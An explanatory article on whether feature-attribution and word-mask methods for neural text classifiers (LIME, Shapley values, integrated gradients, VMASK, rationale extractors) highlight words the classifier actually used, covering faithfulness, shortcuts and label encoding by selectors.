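# Do feature-attribution methods for text classifiers select words that match the task?

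## What it means for a highlighted word to match the task

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for a film review, or sport and business for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why a network made a decision by looking at the numbers inside it. Feature-attribution methods try to give an understandable reason by assigning each word in the text an attribution score, which measures how much the word mattered to the classifier's output. A display then usually highlights the words with the highest scores.

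*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) compares two classifiers with similar architectures that both correctly label the review sentence "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" as positive. An attribution method picks out the three most important words for each classifier, and "clever" is among them for only one. Chen and Ji regard that classifier as easier to interpret, and most readers would probably agree that "clever" should be highlighted. Perhaps the other classifier relied on an odd word, such as "exceedingly", and the highlights show this accurately. Or perhaps it relied on "clever" and the attribution method missed it. The highlighted words would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

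A neural classifier first replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. Each list has 300 numbers in two of the three kinds of network that Chen and Ji tested. The classifier then combines the lists through arithmetic, so one has to estimate the importance of a single word rather than look it up.

A local score estimates a word's importance in a single text, and a global score estimates its importance for the task as a whole. For example, an actor's name might determine the classifier's label for one review but have no effect on any other. A simple way to get a global score is to add up a word's local scores over many texts.

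Methods also differ in when they are applied. A post-hoc method scores words for a classifier that is already trained and leaves it unchanged. Other methods build a scoring component into the classifier and train the two together. Chen and Ji, for example, use word masks, which are values between 0 and 1 that scale each word's embedding. The scores are then learned during training, and the resulting classifier is somewhat different from one trained without them.

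### How three common post-hoc methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method behind the "clever" example. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each resulting copy $z$. It then fits a linear model $g$ with one weight per word by minimising $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, where $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Each word's weight is its score, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

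Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treat the features of an input (here, its words) as the players and the change in the prediction as the payoff. A word's score is the change it makes when it joins the words already present, averaged over every order $O$ in which the $n$ words could arrive:

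$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[\Delta(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\})-\Delta(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in the order $O$, and $\Delta$ is how far the known words move the prediction from its average. Since $n!$ orders are too many to compute for any real text, the practical version samples random orders and replaces absent features with random values.

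Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, need access to the inside of the network. The method starts from a baseline $x'$ that carries no information (for text, embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way, that is, the rates at which the output $F$ responds to each input number:

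$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

Each method relies on an assumption about what it means for a word to be absent, and these assumptions differ. LIME deletes the word, sampled Shapley values replace it with something random, and integrated gradients shrink its embedding to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two methods may be measuring slightly different things, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is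 faulty, but a description of "the most important words" is incomplete unless it names the method used.

### Three questions about one word

Someone who asks whether a highlighted word makes sense is usually asking three questions at once. The first is whether an informed reader would accept the word as evidence for the label, which would make it a task-relevant word. The second is whether it occurs more often with that label than with the others in the dataset, which would make it a label-associated word. The third is whether the classifier used it. Readers can answer the first question and a count over the labelled texts can answer the second, but only experiments on the classifier can provide evidence about the third. Any combination of answers is possible.

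| Would a reader accept it? | Does it go with the label in the data? | Did the classifier use it? | What a highlight on the word means |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A correct highlight on a good reason |
| yes | no | yes | A correct highlight on a good reason that the dataset does not show, perhaps because the word is rare |
| no | yes | yes | A correct highlight on a shortcut, or on evidence the reader had not thought of |
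| no | no | yes | A correct highlight on an accident of training |
| yes | yes | no | An attribution error that looks right |
| yes | no | no | An attribution error that looks right |
| no | yes | no | An attribution error, though the word does reveal something about the dataset |
| no | no | no | An attribution error that looks wrong |

In the four rows in the lower half of the table, the classifier did not use the highlighted word. Each of these highlights is a mistake, even if the word is sensible, and in two of the rows a reader looking at the highlighted text would not suspect one.

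Rare words show why a reader's judgment of a word can differ from its association with labels in the data. In a classifier that Chen and Ji trained on Yelp reviews, the masks gave "funnest" and "craveable" global scores above 0.8. A word that appears only a few times can hardly establish a reliable association with a label. But its embedding may be close to those of more common words of praise, which could be enough for the classifier to treat it as praise too.

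"Used" is also a simplification, because a word can affect the prediction only slightly, or only in combination with another word. The table helps sort suspicions, but the yes or no in its third column will often be a matter of degree.

### Where an odd word can come from

If an attribution method highlights a word that no reader would have picked, the method may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the classifier processes the text in an unexpected way. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for images, where an attribution map for a picture of a locomotive might highlight the railway tracks. There is no ground truth for attribution that would show which explanation is right.

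Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test of attribution methods they could think of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the network and side effects of altering the input. So they used axioms, which are conditions that any decent method should meet. One axiom is that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Axioms can be used to rule out a method, but meeting them doesn't show that a particular highlight is correct, because integrated gradients meets them with any baseline, and a different baseline can produce different scores.

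Some wrong attributions result from random sampling. LIME scores words using a random sample of altered texts, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in those scores. Other wrong attributions result from a method's design. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. Hiding either value leaves the result certain, so a method that hides one value at a time scores both at zero. Shapley values do better because they also consider the case where both values are hidden. The chance of a 1 is then 3/4, and knowing either value raises it to certainty, so the method splits the gain of 1/4 into 1/8 for each. A review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful" could behave like this expression. If either word is deleted, the other is still enough for the prediction, so a method that deletes one word at a time might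 give a minor word the highest score.

A highlighted word that seems unrelated to the task can also be a correct report of what a bad classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test texts. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of the message formatting and have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being a proper reason for it. The high test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut, presumably because the test texts came from the same collection and had the same formatting. The word counts make the diagnosis convincing because they do not depend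 on LIME and they explain why a classifier would have learned to use the word.

Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar case with less evidence. Their classifier sorted questions by the type of answer wanted, and integrated gradients marked "charles" as a trigger for yes/no answers. They call this an undesirable correlation, which seems likely, but they don't report how often "charles" appears in yes/no questions. Without that count, the word could be a shortcut or an accident of training. Overfitting can produce such accidents. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let a neural network overfit a dataset whose features were unrelated to its labels, and they accept that their method then explains what the network learned, even though that knowledge is worthless.

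A highlighted word can also seem wrong because the reader's idea of the task is too narrow, even when the classifier and the attribution are both fine. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested such ideas by asking two graduate students to list words that signal positive and negative film reviews. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) recounts that the two lists correctly classified 58% and 64% of a set of 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, where guessing would give 50%. A third list, drawn up with the help of word counts, reached 69%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because its makers had looked at the test data. That list included "still" as a positive sign and the question mark as a negative one. Hardly anyone would think of these without looking at data, but they make sense because reviewers write "Still, though,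 it was worth seeing" and ask what the director was thinking.

Both "?" and "Posting" are associated with a label in the data, and neither would be on a reader's list. But a reader who goes back to the texts will find sentences in which the question mark expresses exasperation, while "Posting" appears only in message headers and would be useless on texts from anywhere else. This is why the definition of a task-relevant word refers to an *informed* reader. A list of highlighted words without the sentences they came from is a poor basis for calling any of them irrelevant. Chen and Ji call "plot", "of" and "to" irrelevant where LIME selects them in film reviews. It is hard to disagree about "of" and "to", but "plot" is less clear, since reviewers might well mention the plot more often when they have a complaint about it. A count would show whether they do.

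### Why agreement with readers cannot prove faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. For word scores, plausibility means how well the selected words agree with the ones people would select, and faithfulness means how well the scores reflect what the classifier used. An explanation can have either property without the other. For instance, a program trained on human-written explanations will produce sentences that sound right regardless of what the classifier was doing.

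Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. People can judge whether the words fit the label, which is useful to know but belongs in the reader's column of the table.

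Wrong predictions show the problem most clearly. If a classifier calls "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" negative, a faithful explanation has to highlight whatever pushed it towards "negative", which no reader will consider good evidence. A method that highlights "clever", even if that word did not push the classifier towards "negative", would agree more with readers but be less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out faithfulness tests that rely on the correct labels, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* have done.

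Explanations can measurably help people do a job without reflecting how the classifier works. In one invented counterexample, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is random and has nothing to do with how the classifier decided.

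*ICE* (2026) also found almost no correlation between an attribution method's agreement with human annotators and its faithfulness to the classifier. It measured agreement as the overlap between the words the method selected and the words annotators had marked, and faithfulness by altering the text and observing how the classifier responded. The correlation was below 0.04 in either direction for every model. With about 400 texts per model, the comparison could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak link remains possible, but a strong one looks unlikely, at least for this way of measuring faithfulness.

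Nobody can observe a classifier's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that several common measures can rank the same two explanations in different orders. Readers can't judge faithfulness, but there is also no better measure that everyone accepts.

Even a classifier trained with its own word mask does not necessarily use the words the mask favours. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same checks as any post-hoc explanation. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a network that researchers had taken for built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

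They don't think any explanation will pass such checks perfectly. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, and a result from one classifier would then be weak evidence about another.

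## Learning a word mask, and how a mask can mislead

Unlike a post-hoc method, a word mask changes what the classifier receives. A word with a mask value of 0 can't affect anything later in the network, so the mask's scores seem more trustworthy than an estimate made afterwards. They can still mislead, because many learned masks contain few zeros and because the choice of which words to keep can reveal the label even when the words themselves do not.

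### How VMASK learns its scores

The variational word mask, or VMASK, is the method that Chen and Ji proposed. It adds one layer to an ordinary text classifier, between the embeddings and everything else. Each word type in the vocabulary (all occurrences of "clever" are one word type) has a random variable $R$, which is 1 if the layer keeps the word and 0 if it removes it. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the embedding of the word $x_t$ at position $t$, the classifier receives

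$$\mathbf{Z}_t = R_{x_t}\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

A single-layer network takes the word's embedding and outputs $p$, the probability that $R$ is 1. Training adjusts this network and the classifier together, while the embeddings stay fixed.

The training goal comes from the information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about the label and penalises other information about the input:

$$\max\; I(\mathbf{Z};\mathbf{Y})-\beta\, I(\mathbf{Z};\mathbf{X})$$

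Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the text, $\mathbf{Y}$ the label and $\mathbf{Z}$ the masked text. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the price of letting information through. Nobody can compute these two quantities directly for real texts, so Chen and Ji maximise a lower bound on the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid \mathbf{R},\mathbf{x})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{R}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\|\,p_0(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

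The first term is the log probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over random masks. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned probabilities $q$ have moved from a prior $p_0$, a default fixed before training. Chen and Ji set the default to Bernoulli(0.5), a fair coin toss for every word, so that no word starts with an advantage. With this choice the divergence equals a constant minus the entropy $H$ of the mask, and the objective becomes

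$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid \mathbf{R},\mathbf{x})\big]+\beta\, H_q(\mathbf{R}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. For one word it is highest at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at 0 and at 1.

There is a technical obstacle. Training by gradients requires knowing how a small change in $p$ would change the result, and a coin toss that lands on 0 or 1 gives no such information. Chen and Ji get round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. For each outcome $c$ (0 for remove, 1 for keep) it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, computes $s_c=-\log(-\log u)$, and combines this with the probability $\pi_c$ of that outcome:

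$$r_c=\frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_c+s_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big((\log \pi_{c'}+s_{c'})/\tau\big)}$$

If the temperature $\tau$ is low, $r_1$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with probability $p$. It still varies smoothly with $p$, so gradients can pass through it. VMASK draws one random mask per text at each training step.

At test time, VMASK uses no randomness and multiplies each word's embedding by $p$, which is also the word's global score. A score of 0.8 shortens the embedding by a fifth without changing its direction. Chen and Ji compare the method to word dropout, which removes random words during training so that a classifier does not depend on any single one. Word dropout removes every word at the same rate, whereas VMASK learns a separate rate, $1-p$, for each word.

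### Why unneeded words settle near one half

It is easy to assume that the second term of the objective pushes VMASK to remove words. It doesn't. The entropy of one mask variable is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0.693 nats at $p=0.5$ (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). At $p=0.9$ it is 0.325, and at $p=0.1$ it is also 0.325. Moving a word from 0.5 to either value costs the same 0.37 nats, multiplied by $\beta$. The penalty is a charge for certainty, and it costs as much to hide a useless word as to keep a vital one.

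One can also work out where a word should end up. Suppose that everything else in the network stays as it is, and that the log probability of the correct label averages $L_1$ with the word and $L_0$ without it. The part of the objective that depends on $p$ is then $pL_1+(1-p)L_0+\beta H(p)$, which is highest at

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_1-L_0)/\beta}}$$

If the word makes no difference, $L_1=L_0$ and the best score is exactly 0.5. A score of 0.8 requires an average gain of about $1.4\beta$ nats from keeping the word, and a score of 0.9 requires about $2.2\beta$. A word scores below 0.5 only if the classifier predicts better without it. The formula is only approximate because the classifier also changes during training and the small network tends to give similar scores to words with similar embeddings.

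It does fit what Chen and Ji found in a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5, while the ten highest-scoring words, all sentiment words, scored above 0.8. Chen and Ji take this to mean that the classifier is less likely to focus on irrelevant words. That seems right as a comparison, but a score of 0.5 still leaves half of the word's embedding. A word at 0.9 keeps only 1.8 times as much, and a classifier trained with the mask has had plenty of opportunity to adjust to weakened inputs.

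A different default would change this. If it were 0.1, so that the mask removed most words unless they proved useful, the costs would look like this:

| Probability of keeping the word | Cost with a default of 0.5 (nats) | Cost with a default of 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

Unneeded words would then drift down to 0.1, and only words with a large benefit would climb to 0.9.

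$L_1$ and $L_0$ measure success at predicting the labels in the dataset, so a high score is evidence that a word helps predict those labels, whether the word is relevant to the task or a shortcut. A mask trained on the newsgroup posts from the previous section would likely give "Posting" a high score.

### One score for every occurrence

VMASK's small network receives one embedding at a time, without the neighbouring words, so it gives "good" the same score in "a good film" and "not a good film". The classifier may still classify the second phrase correctly, because it also receives "not" and can combine the two words in later layers, but the score can't reflect that interaction. The score also doesn't show which label a word supports, since a mask value has no sign.

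A related problem is that the gain $L_1-L_0$ is an average over all of a word's occurrences. A word like "not" might be decisive in a few reviews and irrelevant in most others, so it could get a modest score even though some predictions depend on it. This is acceptable for a global score, but misleading if someone uses the same scores to highlight the important words in a single review. For single texts, Chen and Ji run LIME and sampled Shapley values on the trained classifier.

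Ge, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to make the mask depend on context in *E-VarM*. Their classifier is BERT, a pretrained language model that processes a text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position, and the hidden states reflect the surrounding words more with each layer. Lower layers mostly capture surface features, middle layers capture syntax and upper layers capture meaning. E-VarM sends the text through BERT once, joins the hidden states from all the layers, and feeds them to a gate network that outputs a probability for each position, so "good" can get a different probability after "not" than elsewhere. It then masks the original embeddings and sends them through BERT again to get the prediction.

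E-VarM keeps the default of 0.5. The second term of its objective is the same entropy term as in VMASK, and it favours 0.5 over 0 as strongly as it favours 0.5 over 1. Ge and colleagues write that this term makes the masks sparse, meaning that they contain more zeros. But if the masks are sparse, something else must be the cause, such as the classifier doing better without certain words.

They also point out that raising $\beta$, the penalty on information, removes more irrelevant material but can make the classifier's internal representations of different labels overlap. E-VarM therefore alternates between two training steps. After each update of the mask, it freezes the gate and trains BERT to bring the representations of texts with the same label closer together and move those with different labels apart. This second step uses the full text, the masked text, and a copy of the text with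 some of the apparently irrelevant words removed.

### Other ways to keep a mask small

Several other methods limit the number of words more directly. Learning to Explain (L2X; Jianbo Chen and colleagues, 2018) has a hard limit of $k$ words. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes its selector as a network that scores every position, then makes $k$ random draws from the resulting distribution, using the same kind of smooth approximation as Gumbel-softmax. The mask at each position is the largest value from any of the draws. Two draws can land on the same word, so the mask keeps at most $k$ words. A second network, the predictor, then classifies the masked text.

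The L2X in Chen and Ji's experiments differs from the original method. It multiplies each embedding by an importance score and trains the whole model for accuracy, with no limit on the number of words selected. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the original.

Rationale extractors have a similar structure and go back to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues. A rationale is the part of a text marked as the reason for a label. A selector chooses words, a predictor sees only those words, and the two train together to get the label right. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give a common form of the penalty on the selector's mask $M$ for a text of length $l$:

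$$\Omega(M)=\lambda_1\left|\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{l}-s\right|+\lambda_2\sum_{t}\lvert M_t-M_{t-1}\rvert$$

The first part keeps the share of selected words close to a target $s$, such as 10%. The second part penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

Bastings and colleagues (2019) later replaced the coin toss for each word with a continuous distribution, the rectified Kumaraswamy, that can still produce exact zeros and ones. They also used an $L_0$ penalty, which counts the words that get through. DiffMask (De Cao and colleagues, 2020) limits the mask in the same way. Ge and colleagues object that $L_0$ penalties put too much weight on small masks and can damage accuracy. The extractor of Paranjape and colleagues (2020) is closer to VMASK because it also uses an information bottleneck, but its designers can adjust the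 default probability to get a sparser mask.

| Method | What has its own mask value | What limits the mask |
|---|---|---|
| VMASK | Each word type | A default of 0.5, which does not favour small masks |
| E-VarM | Each position, using all BERT layers | The same default of 0.5 |
| L2X | Each position | At most $k$ selected words |
| Lei and colleagues, and many successors | Each position | Penalties on length and on broken-up selections |
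| Bastings and colleagues; DiffMask | Each position | A penalty on the number of words kept |
| Paranjape and colleagues | Each position | An adjustable default that can favour removal |

These methods also differ in what they explain. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) points out that researchers often confuse explaining the data with explaining a model. A selector trained on the dataset's labels finds words that predict those labels, while one trained on an existing classifier's outputs finds words that predict what that classifier will do. A rationale extractor is normally trained on the labels, so its selections can't show which words some other classifier used.

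The extractor's predictor receives only the selected words, but the selector reads the whole text. Unselected words can therefore affect the prediction by influencing which words are selected. Supporters of the approach say that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, but this is true only of the predictor taken alone.

### How a selection can give away the label

Suppose that every film review in a dataset has the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed by either "That is it" or "Oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Puli and colleagues used reviews like these in one of their experiments. Each adjective is good or bad with equal probability, and the closing sentence is equally likely to be either one. The closing sentence determines which adjective is really about the film, and the review's label agrees with that adjective 90% of the time. (These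 probabilities come from a mathematical example in the same paper.)

A selector that reads the whole review and passes a few words to a predictor could identify which adjective is about the film, then select "day" if that adjective is good and "movie" if it is bad. Both words appear in every review and neither describes the film. But a predictor trained alongside this selector will learn that "day" means positive and will be right 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy even with the full text. This is encoding, in which a mask reveals the label through its choice of words rather than their meaning. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an even simpler example, in which the selector outputs a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

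A selector that shows only the adjective about the film is also encoding, in a weaker form. For the review "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." it would highlight "hollow". Few readers would object to this, whereas most would be suspicious of a highlight on "day". If we know only that the second adjective is bad, the probability of a negative label is 70%, because half the time that adjective decides the label (90% negative) and half the time it is about the reviewer's day (50%). If we also know that the selector chose that adjective, the probability rises to 90%. The extra information comes from the closing sentence, which the selector used but did not show.

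Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $\mathbf{x}_v=a$ mean that the words at positions $v$ are $a$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ after the selected words are known:

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid \mathbf{x}_v=a$$

In an explanation that doesn't encode, the selected words tell a reader everything about the label that the selection does.

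The definition also covers cases in which the highlighted word fits the label but describes something other than the film. A reviewer might write that their day was terrible and the film was "not great". "Terrible" is usually the stronger sign of a bad review, so a selector that has identified "not great" could highlight "terrible" instead. Although the word describes the day, a reader would probably accept it because it fits the label.

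Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X. It trains a separate evaluator network on texts from which it has removed each word with probability 0.5. Since this removal is random, the evaluator can't learn any code and has to predict from the words themselves. One then gives it the words that the selector chose and measures how well it predicts the label. Puli and colleagues use the average log probability of the correct label as the score, so that higher is better and random guessing between two equally common labels gets −0.69. They then subtract a penalty, which is $\alpha$ times the mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the selected words. The resulting score is STRIPE-X, and they set $\alpha$ to 20. For the invented reviews, exact probabilities give these results:

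| What the selector shows | Accuracy of a predictor trained with it | EVAL-X score | Encoding (nats) | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective about the film, and the closing sentence | 90% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The adjective about the film | 90% | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always the first adjective | 70% | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always the closing sentence | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
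| "day" if the film is good, "movie" if it is bad | 90% | −0.69 | 0.37 | −8.05 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the non-encoding selection in the top row from the pure code in the bottom row. EVAL-X does, and it scores the non-encoding selection highest. But if the selector may show only one item, the adjective about the film gets the best EVAL-X score, even though that selection encodes. STRIPE-X ranks every encoding selection below every non-encoding one, provided that $\alpha$ is large enough and the estimates are accurate.

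STRIPE-X gives a better score to always selecting the first adjective than to selecting the adjective that is about the film. This may seem perverse, because the latter is better evidence in any given review. The argument for this ranking is that someone who sees only "hollow" highlighted will conclude that the closing sentence didn't matter, when reversing it would have changed the selection and often the label. Whether misleading the reader in this way is worse than showing a weak clue surely depends on what the reader wants to know. The false conclusion matters more to someone checking how a classifier works than to someone who wants a quick summary of the review.

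Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to label such reviews and explicitly told it to list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective about the film but left out the closing sentence. The STRIPE-X score for its five most common selection patterns was −2.78. So a selection can encode even when no predictor was trained alongside the selector.

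VMASK is largely protected from encoding because its small network never receives the whole text, so it can't infer the label first and then select words to match. The same limit prevents it from handling negation. E-VarM's gate receives hidden states in which BERT has already combined information from the entire text, and its classifier trains together with the gate. Together, these two features make encoding possible, so a good prediction from E-VarM's selected words is weaker evidence that those words are the reason.

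### Selectors and predictors that adapt to each other

A selector can learn to encode the label without being designed to. When a selector and a predictor train together, the objective improves whenever the predictor gets the label right, and a shared code is one way to achieve that. Jethani and colleagues proved that it is the best way when the input determines the label with certainty, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalizes each extra selected feature. Under these conditions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input. For a two-label task, it could pick the first word of every positive text and the second word of every negative one, whatever those words are.

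They demonstrated this with L2X on images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, and the EVAL-X evaluator got only 11.4% right from the same pixels, about the rate expected from guessing. For INVASE, a similar method that penalizes each selected feature instead of setting a limit, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X.

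Real training doesn't always reach the optimum in the proof. Jethani and colleagues built artificial datasets in which one feature determines which other features matter, as the closing sentence does in the film reviews. In theory, the jointly trained methods should never select this feature, but L2X and INVASE selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in one case and a generous limit in the other. A selection from such a method may therefore be partly faithful, and nobody can tell how faithful by looking at it.

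Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs and lets only the selector adapt, so the predictor cannot learn a code. REAL-X always selected the deciding feature in the artificial data, and on the digits its accuracy was 93.8%, or 86.7% under EVAL-X. The EVAL-X result somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor and the evaluator were trained the same way. Two radiologists provided better independent support when they ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method 2.29.

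But REAL-X can fail when it is allowed to show only a little of the input. Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulated task and to one of four image patches in another. It encoded on at least 80% of the examples in the first task and on all of them in the second, by showing the piece that determined the label and hiding the information that made that piece decisive. A strict limit on the number of highlighted words makes an explanation easier to read, but it can also make it impossible to explain a label without encoding.

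Long texts are also difficult for EVAL-X and REAL-X. If each word of a 268-word film review (the average length in one common dataset) has a 0.5 chance of removal, the network nearly always trains on more than 100 words. A selection of five or ten words is then very different from its training inputs, and a low score might result from this difference rather than from encoding. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator may not reach its optimum in practice, though in their tests it gave results similar to those of separate models trained on each subset of features.

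For text, the most direct evidence of co-adaptation comes from Liu and colleagues. They ask whether a selector and a predictor could create a misleading correlation even in a dataset that has none. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Early in training, the selector might by chance pick full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. The predictor receives only the selected text, where full stops are now correlated with positive labels, so it starts to use them. Picking full stops in positive reviews then improves the objective, and the correlation grows. In symbols, $P(Y=1\mid T)=P(Y=1)$ for some trivial pattern $T$ in the dataset, but $P(Y=1\mid T,g)>P(Y=1)$ once a selector $g$ chooses the text.

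Liu and colleagues show a beer review in which this seems to have happened. The task was to judge what the review says about the beer's appearance, and human annotators had marked the words that describe it. The extractor predicted the right label but selected a single full stop as its rationale. Liu and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

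Their experiment is more systematic. They made a selector choose a random 10% of each beer review, regardless of the label, and trained a predictor to judge the beer's aroma from these selections. It reached about 95% accuracy in training, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The selections apparently didn't contain enough opinion to explain this accuracy, because the predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right when given the same selections.

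The 58% figure could understate how much evidence the fragments contain, because a predictor that has only seen full reviews may handle fragments badly. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had mostly memorised accidental patterns in its training texts. The experiment shows that a predictor can find something to rely on in almost any selection, but it doesn't by itself show the second half of the argument, that a selector will then reinforce the accidental pattern.

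As a solution, Liu and colleagues propose adding a third network, an attacker, which searches each text for a selection that would make the predictor give the *wrong* label. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as evidence of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops in a negative review and cause an error. The predictor then trains to give all labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection, so it stops treating full stops as evidence. This should work well when a text contains real evidence for only one label. In a mixed review labeled negative, however, the attacker might select genuine praise, and the predictor would learn to discount some good evidence too. Liu and colleagues report that the method outperforms other recent rationale extractors on six text datasets.

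### What happens when soft values become highlights

Freezing the classifier's weights also prevents co-adaptation, because the classifier then cannot learn a code. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trains a masking network for a finished classifier in this way. The training objective rewards a mask for preserving the correct classification, and for leaving the classifier as uncertain as possible when the mask is inverted to let through what it had blocked. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth.

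They tested it on DNA sequences, not prose. The classifier assigns a sequence of 1,500 DNA letters to a genus (out of 1,878), a phylum and a superkingdom, and it processes the letters in groups of six that take the place of words. With the learned masks it was almost as accurate as without them. But the mask values were soft, with an average of 0.73. When Berman and colleagues rounded every value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell sharply (the figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight):

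| What the classifier received | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Rounded mask | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

The mask clearly picked out useful parts, since the rounded selection scored far higher than the parts it left out (40.86% against 4.92% for genus). But the 69.88% came from the soft mask, and a display that highlights every group with a value above 0.5 shows the rounded one. A person looking at that display would think the highlighted parts were enough for the classification, when they gave only 40.86%.

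Part of this drop may have come from the blanks left by the rounded mask rather than from the lost information, because the frozen classifier was not trained on sequences with pieces blanked out. Berman and colleagues checked this by extracting the selected stretches and classifying each one separately, without blanks. Genus accuracy was then 36.32%, so the blanks are probably not the main problem, although short stretches are also unfamiliar inputs for a classifier trained on full-length sequences.

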